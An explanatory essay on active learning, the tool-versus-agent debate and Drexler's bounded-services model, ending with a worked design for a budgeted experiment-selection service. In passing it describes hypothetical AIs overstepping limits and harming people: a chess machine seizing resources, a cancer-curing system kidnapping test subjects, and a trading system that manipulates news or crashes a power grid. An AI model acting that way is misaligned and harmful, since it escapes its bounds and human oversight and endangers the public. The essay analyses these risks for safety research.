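# Active learning as a bounded AI service: the comprehensive-services reply and its critics

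## What is active learning, and why is it said to turn tools into agents?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the system chooses which data to obtain next, by requesting labels, selecting training examples or proposing experiments. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect the examples and label them with the right answers before training begins. Active learning aims to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels, which is useful because labelling can take a lot of expert time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking up recorded speech phoneme by phoneme can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours of a trained linguist's time for one minute of audio.

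Active learning matters to AI safety because of an argument about whether powerful AI systems can remain tools. Many people would like these systems to compute answers and leave the acting to humans. Critics reply that a system learns faster when it chooses its own data, that choosing data is already a way of acting, and that people trying to build better tools will therefore end up building agents. A counter-reply, drawn from Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a collection of task-focused services, is that choosing data can itself be a narrow service with a fixed budget. Judging between these positions requires knowing what choosing data involves.

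### How a system chooses its data

An active learner has two parts, a predictor and an experiment selector. The predictor learns from results and produces the classifications or forecasts that people want. The selector ranks candidate data points or picks the next one. The two run in a loop. The predictor trains on the few labels available, the selector scores the candidates, an outside source labels the top-scoring one, and the predictor trains again. The worry about agency is about the selector, since the predictor can be the same logistic regression that a passive system uses.

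In the commonest arrangement the selector works from a pool of unlabelled data. A popular rule, uncertainty sampling, picks whichever item the predictor is least sure how to classify. Settles illustrates it with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. Thirty random labels gave a classifier with 70% accuracy, and thirty labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave 90%. On a real task, sorting Usenet posts about baseball from posts about hockey, the gap after thirty labels was smaller, 81% against 73%. (A variant takes items one at a time from a stream and decides on the spot whether each is worth a label.)

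A selector can also compose its queries from scratch, which gives it more freedom but can produce queries that people can't answer. When Lang and Baum tried this on handwriting in 1992, many of the images their system generated contained no recognisable symbol, so the human annotators couldn't label them meaningfully.

In adaptive experiments, the label is the result of the experiment. Settles describes the "robot scientist" of King and colleagues, which ran experiments on yeast. Each query was a mutant strain in a particular mixture of chemicals, and the label was whether the strain thrived. Choosing experiments actively cut the cost of materials threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with running random ones. Settles classes the robot's experiments as composed queries, which is mathematically fair, but unlike a request to label a photograph,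 each one consumes reagents and moves a robot.

### Finding a threshold

A one-dimensional example shows most simply how large the gain can be. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 has a label, which is 0 up to some unknown threshold and 1 beyond it, and the task is to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

The threshold must lie in the gap between the highest point known to be a 0 and the lowest point known to be a 1. If that gap has width w, a randomly chosen point lands inside it with probability w, and the label of any point outside it is already predictable. Once the gap is 0.01 wide, about ninety-nine random labels in a hundred add no information. Narrowing the gap to 0.001 with random labels takes on the order of 1,000 of them.

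With chosen labels, the selector always queries the midpoint of the gap, so each answer halves the gap. After ten queries the width is 1/1,024, just under the target. The advantage over random labels grows with the precision required. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes on the order of a million random labels, or twenty chosen ones.

According to Settles, the number of labels needed to learn a threshold grows as 1/ε with passive learning but only as log(1/ε) with active learning, where ε is the largest acceptable error rate. Settles also reports that Freund and colleagues proved the same exponential saving for richer families of models, under a Bayesian assumption about how the true model arises. For these families, the number of labels falls from d/ε to d·log(1/ε), where d measures a family's flexibility.

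Such gains depend on favourable conditions. The line has one dimension, its labels contain no errors, and some threshold fits them perfectly. If the first label is wrong, the search moves into the wrong half and never returns. In higher dimensions, even without noise, Settles notes that linear classifiers can need on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, which is no improvement on passive learning. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that active learning is easy when the good candidate classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of the examples, because the selector can then concentrate on that fraction. On the line they disagree only inside the gap, which is why halving works so well. For noisy problems, *Activized Learning* (2011) presents a passive algorithm and proves that, for any active algorithm, there is some distribution of data on which the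 passive one needs labels in proportion to 1/ε and the active one achieves no better rate.

Uncertainty sampling can also fail in a more mundane way. If the first few labels miss a whole cluster of data, and the predictor is confidently wrong about that cluster, uncertainty sampling will never query it. Practitioners seem to know that the benefits vary. In a survey that Settles cites, 91% of researchers who had used active learning in large annotation projects said it had fully or partly met their expectations, but 20% of respondents had avoided it because they doubted it would work for them.

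### Tools, agents and the data they start from

The terms "tool AI" and "agent AI" come from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who in 2012 criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference. In his account, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data, and summarises the calculation for a person to use. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then takes the action.

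Karnofsky's example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The software scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it picks another. Karnofsky thought people should picture general AI working this way by default, and that it would be far safer than an agent because a program that only displays results has no reason to trick anyone.

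Both of his definitions start from an "existing data set D", and he doesn't explain in either where D came from. This omission hardly matters for route planning, but it matters a great deal for a system meant to do science, because deciding what to measure is a large part of the work. Active learning comes into the dispute because of this omission.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic: people who must approve every step slow a system down, so firms will remove them. The other concerns intelligence. Gwern claims that agents will be better even at inference and learning, the very work in which a tool is supposed to specialise. (The "want" in the title is a figure of speech. The pressure acts on the people who build and buy the systems.)

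Gwern collects results in which an adaptive choice beats a fixed rule at each of five levels. Within a single computation, a neural network can devote more processing to some parts of the input than to others, as attention mechanisms do, or compute for longer on hard cases. During training, some rule must determine which examples go into the next batch and how large a correction to make. The third level is the choice of data, where active learning belongs, and the fourth is the design of the network itself. At the outermost level, the system acts on the world through experiments or play. A sequential trial, which checks its results as they arrive, can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design needs. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which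 exposed it to positions that did not appear in the human games.

Choosing its own data helps a system so much partly because, as in the threshold example, most data points lie far from any boundary in doubt and the system learns little from them. Gwern adds that human experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so their records contain few examples of them, and a predictor trained on those records is weakest once a situation is no longer routine. Some skills also require a long chain of correct steps. A file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system could not learn gripping from it. The system has to try its best guess, observe the result and try a better one.

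The word "action" covers a lot in this list, perhaps too much. An attention mechanism is a weighted sum inside one pass through a network. A program full of weighted sums can still do just what Karnofsky's tool does, and people who fear agents aren't worried about those. Gwern answers that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers, and that the more layers an algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. That may well be right about performance, but danger need not rise at the same rate, since choosing among chemical reactions can do far more harm than choosing among stored photographs.

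### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a proof, which he calls trivial, that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent that takes no actions besides communication is a tool, so an agent can do equally well by behaving as a tool where acting does not help, and can do better where acting helps.

Learning theory has a rigorous version of the same step. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out that any passive algorithm that learns from n random labels can be turned into an active one that requests those n labels and then runs the passive algorithm on them. The best active learner therefore never needs more labels than the best passive learner.

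This holds for the best possible policy. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and the same paper treats the size of the gap as one of the theory's main interests. The gap is enormous for the threshold, but there is no gap in the worst cases for linear classifiers.

Training also may not find a good policy even if one exists. On this point the proof relies on two assumptions that Gwern states, and one is that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. A system with more options has more to learn, and Gwern concedes that this takes additional data, so overall efficiency could rise or fall, and that training may need much more computation.

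The second assumption is that the system's horizon is long enough to make exploration worthwhile. An exploratory step uses resources now and brings its benefit later, so a system whose objective counts only the present step has no reason to take it. In the threshold example, the whole investigation lasts ten queries. Halving the gap is the most informative query at each step, so a selector that looks one query ahead finds the threshold as quickly as one that plans all ten. Other problems may require looking further ahead, but the horizon only has to cover the investigation, which can be short.

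Another difficulty with the comparison is that Gwern's tool gives its best guess on a static dataset "and that's that," whereas Karnofsky's tool could also do active learning. If the actions it scores are experiments, and the parameter is the information each experiment should yield, the tool can rank the possible experiments for a chemist, who runs the first one, adds the result to the data and asks for a new ranking. The software executes nothing. This is slower than having a robot run the experiments unattended, so the economic argument still applies, but the argument from intelligence does not rule out such a tool.

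### How the claim has aged

Eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, a forum discussion called *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisited the debate. One commenter credited Karnofsky with something like foresight of the generative AI boom, since the early chatbots computed text and left the rest to people. The same commenter thought Gwern was proving right in the end, because developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could.

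The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed with Gwern about where the intelligence would come from. He granted that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not insist on a human in every loop. But he argued that training a predictor on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. Large non-agentic models would supply most of the intelligence, and agents would be light adaptations of them. He gave the example of GPT-3.5, where he wrote that 99.9% of the computation had gone into the predictor.

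The 99.9% figure is out of date. Developers still begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge fixed corpus. But they now make more use of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the laboratories' spending on it as still generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI said that its Grok 4 model had used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Even after a tenfold rise, reinforcement learning may still be a small share of the computation used in training. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* observes that it started so low that developers could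 multiply it by 10 or even 100 before doubling the total.

By 2026, reinforcement learning took a large share of training computation in at least some models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model for which the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base, until post-training (everything after pretraining) had used more computation than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor puts 85% of the computation into additional training and reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the recipe included further pretraining on code, so the 85% covers some pretraining as well as post-training. Cursor is also an extreme case because it started from an open model that another company had already pretrained. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured a full pipeline and found that reinforcement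 learning took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of the total, excluding offline data generation. In the reasoning models, most of the computation for reinforcement learning went into running the model to produce its own attempts.

A training stage's share of computation does not show how much it adds to capability, and the evidence on capability can be read in two ways. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that eighteen months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes capability mainly to pretraining. He writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (dated to 22 November by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026) that the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large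 corpus, and that reinforcement learning and similar techniques draw out abilities already latent in it. His measure is log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and he associates values below 0.8 with the recent leaps in mathematics and cybersecurity.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi draws the opposite conclusion from the same graph. He argues that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress over that period must have come almost entirely from post-training, with pretraining improving again only from GPT-5.3. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges a point that supports Zvi's reading, which is that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capabilities without lowering perplexity at all.

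*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests how the two readings fit together. It found that the more pretraining a model had, the higher the performance it could reach through reinforcement learning. The models had only 20 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier system, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the larger record. Barak seems to have been right that the predictor is the foundation, but wrong that little would be built on it. Gwern was right that learning from one's own attempts would add a great deal.

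But a system can learn from its own attempts without deciding what to investigate. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh describes how a laboratory can train a coding model by setting a thousand agents to build the same missing feature, each in an identical copy of the software. People choose the feature and the test. The model's behaviour shapes its training data, which is enough to count as action in Gwern's sense, but the training does not require the model to keep a purpose from one attempt to the next.

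The search for a threshold requires even less. It needs only a stored interval, a rule for choosing the next query and a rule for stopping, and it ends after ten queries. A long research programme, at least when people run it, seems to need a lasting goal. Which instrument to build this year depends on which experiments will be worth running in five years, and somebody has to keep the same aim throughout. Does choosing data well require such a goal, or only a short procedure that people can start again whenever they have a question?

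## What does the services reply claim?

According to the services reply, it is enough for people to keep the long-term aim and, whenever they have a question, start a system that chooses data for that question, spends a fixed budget and stops. Someone who gives this reply can accept all of Gwern's claims about how much faster a system learns when it chooses its own data, and deny only that choosing data requires a system with a lasting goal.

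The premises come from Eric Drexler, an engineer who made his name in nanotechnology and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets them out over forty sections, none of which is about active learning. The reply is therefore a reconstruction, and its conclusion about choosing data is an inference from his premises.

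### Where the model came from

Around 1990, Drexler discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a narrow goal can lead to an enormous subgoal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess could improve its play by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Minsky also told Drexler to write up their discussions. Drexler (2018) admitted in a talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that this had taken him decades.

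He did it in a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. The institute published the collection as a technical report in January 2019. The sections overlap, and an argument often spans more than one.

Like the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, many of those people pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues a goal in the world and makes itself more intelligent to reach it. Drexler thought this picture was based too much on human minds. He proposed starting from how people actually produce AI, through research and development, and from their use of it to get tasks done.

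An AI service, in his sense, delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the text is in the other language. A translator would do better work if it knew more about history, chemistry and psychology, and in principle it could know more than any person does, but it would use all of that knowledge to translate the passage at hand. A definition on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, contrasts such a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

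Such services become Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, when together they cover nearly every task, including developing new services. Drexler said in the talk that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). The collection is general even though no single system has to do everything, because someone who needs a new ability can ask a development service to build a system that has it.

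The services model allows for agents. In the talk, Drexler was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars qualify, and he regards them as useful products. He therefore distinguishes tasks with an end point from open-ended goals, whereas Karnofsky distinguished software that displays an answer from software that carries it out. A robot that runs fifty experiments overnight without asking anyone is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it can still be a service in Drexler's model.

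This makes the services reply stronger than Karnofsky's against Gwern's economic argument, because a firm can stop approving every step and still be using a bounded service. But the reply also gives up Karnofsky's main safeguard, that nothing happens until a person acts, and relies on the service's bounds instead.

### The premises

The argument has five premises, each of which Drexler defends in a different part of the report:

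1. Learning and competence are separable, so a system can perform a task without learning from it (section 2).
2. Open-ended training, even training driven by curiosity, can produce skills for bounded tasks (section 7).
3. Optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task (section 8.6).
4. A central process can learn from the pooled experience of many systems, so a deployed system need not learn by acting (sections 16 and 18).
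5. Instrumental incentives, which are reasons to gain resources, access or influence because they help with some other goal, come from goals of indefinite scope and duration. Practical tasks are bounded, or people can make them so (section 19).

According to the services reply, a system can choose experiments or training data as a bounded service, without the lasting goals that make agents dangerous. Drexler does not draw this conclusion himself.

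**Learning and competence.** People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Drexler points out that even a human can perform well without being able to learn. An expert given a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. Each released version of a system can be fixed software, and the rewards that shape its behaviour in training play no part once it is in use.

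Active learning looks like a counterexample because it alternates between choosing what to query and learning from the answers. Separating the selector, which chooses, from the predictor, which learns, removes some of the difficulty. In the search for a threshold, for example, the selector always queries the midpoint of the stored interval, and only the interval changes. Developers can test and settle such a rule before release and leave the learning to the predictor. But in uncertainty sampling, the selector's choices change as the predictor learns, even though the rule stays the same, and a test before release can't cover all of them.

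A person can write down a good selection rule for the threshold. In a less tidy field, developers might have to train the selector, which would probably involve a lot of exploration. Drexler accepts this, noting that agents have trouble learning long sequences of actions when the only signal is whether they reached the end state, and that researchers have had more success with algorithms that seek out novel experiences. This is close to Gwern's description of how agents come to outperform tools.

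Drexler answers that curiosity is a feature of the training, and that the resulting skills can serve a bounded task. Someone could practise an unlimited range of bounded tasks, however curious and imaginative they were, without acquiring anything like a life goal. If training did produce an opaque agent with troublesome goals, he thinks developers could use its abilities to build a more compact system that keeps only the general capacity to learn.

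This is the least secure step in the argument. It shows that skills do not logically imply goals. Whether a particular course of training instils both skills and goals is an empirical question, but the work he cites on curiosity is about how well the agents learn and perform.

Drexler argues that building a bounded selector doesn't require an unbounded agent. If it did, the selector's bounds would be little reassurance. He says that designing a system for a given task, on given machines and within an acceptably short time, involves no open-ended activity in the world, and that the same is true of designing the system that does the designing, and so on at each higher level.

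He also makes a more surprising claim, that stronger optimisation makes a system narrower. Just as a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers, an AI system optimised hard for one task tends to lose any ability the task doesn't need, because that ability wastes computation. The claim requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalise resource use and unintended effects on people.

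For an experiment selector, the penalty for unintended effects is difficult to set. Reagents and machine hours have prices, but somebody has to think of a side effect before they can assign it a penalty.

Each person has to learn to drive individually, but self-driving cars can pool their experience by sending their records to a central developer, who trains one improved driver and installs it in all of them. Drexler observes that N cars together gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and that the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. He put Tesla's output of cars with self-driving hardware at about 100,000 a year. That many cars on the road would accumulate a century of one car's driving in about nine hours. If developers also promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular car will encounter that error is at most 1/N.

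Reinforcement learning often has the same structure. The training system runs many copies of an agent, records what happens and adjusts the agent's controller. The copies act in the environment, but a separate algorithm does the learning. Drexler mentions that some copies take actions that improve the learning but lower their own reward. This is relevant to Gwern's assumption that exploration needs a long horizon. When copies share their experience, one can give up reward to explore and later versions can benefit, so no copy has to plan far ahead.

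Even with pooling, however, either the cars or somebody at the centre must decide which roads the cars most need to learn about. The savings also depend on having many systems with similar tasks, so a laboratory with one expensive instrument (N = 1) gets none.

Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent agent to the same few instrumental subgoals: preserving itself, keeping its goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. His orthogonality thesis was that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

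Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the argument about subgoals. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Bostrom's subgoals help an agent whose final goals concern the future. A translator gains nothing from a data centre that would be finished long after the sentence was translated, so optimisation would discourage it from trying to build one. Drexler then examines the tasks involved in providing services (consulting users, configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data, making upgrades) and finds that each is bounded too. He grants that an economy of services would still drift towards the same subgoals, a tendency he calls a "tropism".

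This premise depends as much on a limit on resources as on a deadline. Minsky's chess machine has to play only one game, but its goal is dangerous because "the best possible game" puts no limit on the resources it may use. An experiment selector told to find the best possible answer to a question would have the same problem, however narrow the question.

### From the premises to active learning

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that choosing experiments is a practical task of the kind Drexler describes. This seems reasonable, since the task has a client who asks the question, and people can limit the number of experiments and the time. The system hands over its results when it reaches a limit.

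Drexler also comes close to the conclusion himself. He lists several services that AI developers already used, including developing training sets and searching for better network architectures and hyperparameters (settings, such as the size of each correction, that ordinary training does not adjust). An architecture search runs in much the same loop as active learning, with the system choosing each experiment. It proposes a network, trains it, measures its performance and uses the score to propose another. People define the space of possible designs and decide when to stop the search. In the talk, Drexler said that such systems had already begun to outperform human designers.

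These precedents support the inference well for experiments run inside a computer, but less well for chemistry or medicine, where a trial uses up materials and can hurt someone. The premises also don't imply that a bounded selector would learn as fast as an unbounded one. This matters because Gwern's argument was about performance, and a safe service could still be too slow for anyone to want it.

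### Research as a division of labour

Drexler's discussion of biomedical research gives the clearest picture of how services might do science. He takes his example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who imagined a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares concluded that specifying what we want is very hard.

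Drexler questions whether anyone would set the task that way. Developing even one diagnostic test draws on many kinds of expertise, and he finds it difficult to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for a single system to learn. He expects a variety of systems instead, with some developing techniques, some modelling biological processes, and others carrying out experiments or analysing the data. Project managers, competing groups, reviewers, regulators and patients would be involved as usual.

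He singles out three areas that need strong human oversight: the investment of resources, experiments on living organisms and clinical use. Ethics, law and institutional rules generally require oversight there already, so he counts that oversight as part of the task. AI could make overseeing easier. One system might describe the likely human consequences of a research plan, and another might predict which parts people would object to, so that they could focus their limited attention on those parts.

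An experiment selector would fit into this arrangement. It would propose the next assay, a second system would run it, a third would analyse the result, and a person would decide whether to fund another round of work. In Soares's example, one system has both the goal of curing cancer and the means to pursue it. In the services arrangement, the funders, doctors and patients have that goal, and the selector only helps find out, say, which of forty compounds binds to a protein.

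The arrangement depends on who allocates the resources. Drexler expects AI to automate managerial as well as technical tasks, with people overseeing them. If that oversight became a formality, and a system decided year after year which lines of research to continue, people would in practice no longer control the long-term aim.

His second case is a design service for engineers, and its central loop is closer to active learning. A client explains in ordinary language, perhaps with sketches, what they want to build. One part of the system turns the conversation into an informal description, and another turns that into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates a candidate design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and tries again. It stores useful designs in a shared library. Designs that survive screening and comparison may go into use, and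 experience with them informs later work.

Drexler chose this case because it looks dangerous. The system has to model the outside world, make plans and communicate with people, the abilities that worried Bostrom. But when Drexler breaks the work into parts, he finds none whose task includes improving its own structure or steering the future of the world. He adds that a single opaque agent would have to perform all the same subtasks.

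In the design service, testing a candidate means running a simulation, so a bad candidate wastes some computing time. In a laboratory version, the test would be a physical event, so the selector would affect the world before any person had approved a result. The shared library lets a new run benefit from earlier ones, which makes sense for research, but it also means that some of what a run produces remains after it ends.

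### What people could build and what they will build

Drexler says his model is both a description and a prescription. He describes a pattern in which developers already produce AI through research and development and the products perform tasks, and he claims this pattern can continue up to superintelligent abilities. He also recommends that developers deliberately keep to it because it is safer. He considers this overlap fortunate because people more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they are already doing.

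In the reply about active learning, the claim that useful tools don't have to become agents requires only that people could build bounded selectors that work well. Gwern, however, was predicting what people will build, which requires different evidence. He could accept all five premises and still expect firms to prefer an open-ended agent because it earns more.

Drexler thinks people would have only a weak practical motive to build a self-improving general agent. He argues that a full set of services, including the service of building new ones, would offer everything useful that such an agent could, and in separate parts that people can test, compare and use to check one another. He adds that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems, as opposed to tactical ones that need a fast response.

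But his forecast is more guarded than the slogan "services instead of agents" suggests. He writes that AGI will probably arrive unless people actively prevent it, because so many want to build it, and that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He predicts that powerful services will come first, or easily could, and that people will then have them available when they need to deal with dangerous agents.

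### Drexler's own warnings

Drexler says repeatedly that calling something a service does not make it harmless. His example in section 7.7 is the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible. He observed that it did this very well and was continuing to learn. Each conversation ended, but the short task gave no protection because the problem was what the objective rewarded. A selector that tested messages on people to find which ones held their attention could stay within a fixed budget every time and still harm them.

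In Section 14, Drexler lists several risks. Services could help people build dangerous agents, make criminals and hostile states more capable, disrupt whole industries and supply products that people welcome but that harm them. He also warns that services could interact to produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of when this happens. He sees people deliberately building adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, as an especially difficult problem.

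In section 18.9, Drexler describes a hypothetical reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, and then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It lacks every separation that the services reply relies on, because it learns while it acts, has no budget, and has a task that never ends. Drexler comments that the levels of a system "can be collapsed", which means that learning and performance stay separate only as long as developers keep them separate.

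### What he changed his mind about

In 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, Drexler compared the report with what had happened since. He thought its abstract model had held up quite well, although the technology looked nothing like what he had expected. He also stressed that he had never meant to dismiss worries about agents, only to add other possibilities to the discussion.

Drexler's largest correction concerned specialisation. In 2019 he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But large language models translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with one set of learned parameters. In his revised view, a general model can still fill a narrow role because developers can adapt it to a task with further training and instructions. He may be right, but this weakens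 the argument that optimisation removes whatever a task doesn't need. If a laboratory uses a general language model to choose its experiments, the model has many abilities unrelated to the experiments, and only its instructions, training and access keep it to the task.

He was more reassured by how language models learn. They had acquired broad knowledge of the world from text, with little or no trial and error. This seemed to him to confirm that learning and acting are separable. It also made him less worried about extensive reinforcement learning in human-like environments, since developers could add small amounts of it for particular tasks. This reassurance is weaker now, because reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition in some models.

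He conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable. He also judged that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. He did not revisit sections 26 to 37, which include the design service and the biomedical case.

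Drexler's more recent writing keeps to the same general position. His January 2025 essay "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", listed in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, starts from the idea that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe but need not trust it. In November 2025 he published "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything". Its opening lines, as forwarded by Henson (2025), trace our intuitions about intelligence to our having known only intelligences that evolved biologically, a point he had also made in 2019.

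Drexler qualified that title in the 2023 review. He wrote that language models show how intelligence can emerge without goals, but that they can readily play the role of a system with goals. Depending on the prompt, the same model might pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest. He called this update to his argument about rational agents "far from reassuring". If he is right, a general model used to choose experiments has no bounds of its own, so the people who set up the service have to supply them.

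## How would a bounded experiment-selection service work?

People set most of the service's bounds before it starts, through the inputs they give it. Drexler's premises and Bayesian experimental design are together enough to specify the service. Bayesian experimental design is the standard method of choosing experiments by how much their results are expected to change a set of probabilities.

### Inputs, loop and outputs

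Suppose a laboratory's cell cultures keep dying, and the staff think one of their reagents is contaminated. They ask the service which one. For each reagent, they supply the hypothesis that it is the contaminated one, with a starting probability. They also supply a menu of permitted experiments with the cost of each, a budget for the run and a stopping rule, such as stopping when one hypothesis reaches 99% probability or when no affordable experiment would help.

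The service then repeats five steps:

1. The predictor works out how likely each result of each permitted experiment would be if each hypothesis were true.
2. The selector scores each experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the question, relative to its cost.
3. The selector picks the best experiment that the remaining budget can pay for.
4. A person or a machine runs the experiment and records the result.
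5. The service raises the probability of the hypotheses that best predicted the result and lowers the probability of the others.

When the stopping rule applies, the service returns its answer, the uncertainty that remains and a log of what it did.

The predictions have to come before the result. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn the laws of a test environment by experimenting in it. The system freezes a prediction for each hypothesis before any experiment. A single result then eliminates every hypothesis whose prediction it contradicts, and nobody can save a hypothesis by adjusting it afterwards.

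The log lets people check the reasoning. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) sets out a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence and records each hypothesis from proposal to verdict. In its three test tasks, every hypothesis that the agent proposed with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. That may mean the agent had good judgement or that it went looking for confirmation, and a reviewer can use the full record to try to find out which.

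The service can reach a wrong conclusion if its list of hypotheses omits the true cause. If a faulty incubator were killing the cultures, every test culture would die whatever went into it, and the service would attribute the deaths to whichever reagents had been in all of them. The staff can reduce this risk by including "none of these" as a hypothesis. They could also let the service propose new hypotheses, as the agent in the auditing protocol did, but a new hypothesis can widen the question, so a person should decide whether to add it.

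### Scoring an experiment

The score is the expected information gain, or EIG. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this form of it:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ | I)] − E_y( H[p(θ | I, x, y)] )

Here x is the experiment being considered and θ is the unknown answer to the question. I is the information available so far, so p(θ | I) gives the current probability of each possible answer. H is entropy, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. In bits, it is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Sixteen equally likely answers have an entropy of 4 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0 bits. The experiment's result is y, which is unknown in advance, so E_y averages over all possible results, weighting each by the probability the predictor assigns to it.

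The formula subtracts the uncertainty expected after the experiment from the uncertainty now. Say one of sixteen reagents is toxic, each is equally suspect, and a technician can add any group of them to a healthy culture and see whether it dies. Testing eight together leaves eight suspects either way, so uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3, a gain of 1 bit. Testing one alone has a 1 in 16 chance of identifying the toxic reagent and a 15 in 16 chance of leaving fifteen suspects. The average uncertainty left is 3.66 bits, so the gain is only about a third of a bit. The single test is therefore worth choosing only if it costs no more than about a third as much as the group test.

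This arithmetic can choose experiments better than a capable model's own judgement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* applied the formula to probabilities stated by a model called Ibis0. This extracted roughly 2.5 times as much information as the best policy based on a frontier model, although the top policies were statistically tied on one dataset, Tahoe. When asked directly which experiment to run, without extended reasoning, Ibis0 did no better than the other naive policies. This is encouraging for the services reply, because the part that chooses experiments can be a short formula that people can inspect.

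### The question and the world

The formula limits the service only if θ is defined narrowly. If θ covers only the sixteen reagents, no series of experiments can yield more than 4 bits in total. Once the responsible reagent is known, every further experiment scores zero, even if it would fascinate a biologist.

If θ covered the world in general, almost any measurement with an uncertain result would score above zero. The selector could sequence the dead cells, then compare them with cells from other laboratories, then request a better sequencer. Other facts would remain unknown after each measurement, so only the budget would end the run.

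A question can also look narrow when it isn't. The question of whether a company's shares will rise next year has only two possible answers, and so at most 1 bit of uncertainty, but nearly anything about the economy could bear on it. Noisy measurements can bring uncertainty close to zero without ever eliminating it, so the people who set the question also need to decide how much certainty is enough.

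### Sixteen suspects and three tests

The service now has a budget of three units and a choice of group tests. Each test uses one unit, always gives the correct result and splits the remaining suspects in half.

| Test | Suspects before | Suspects after | Bits left | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two reagents remain, each with a probability of one half. The service reports both, states that 1 bit is unresolved and stops.

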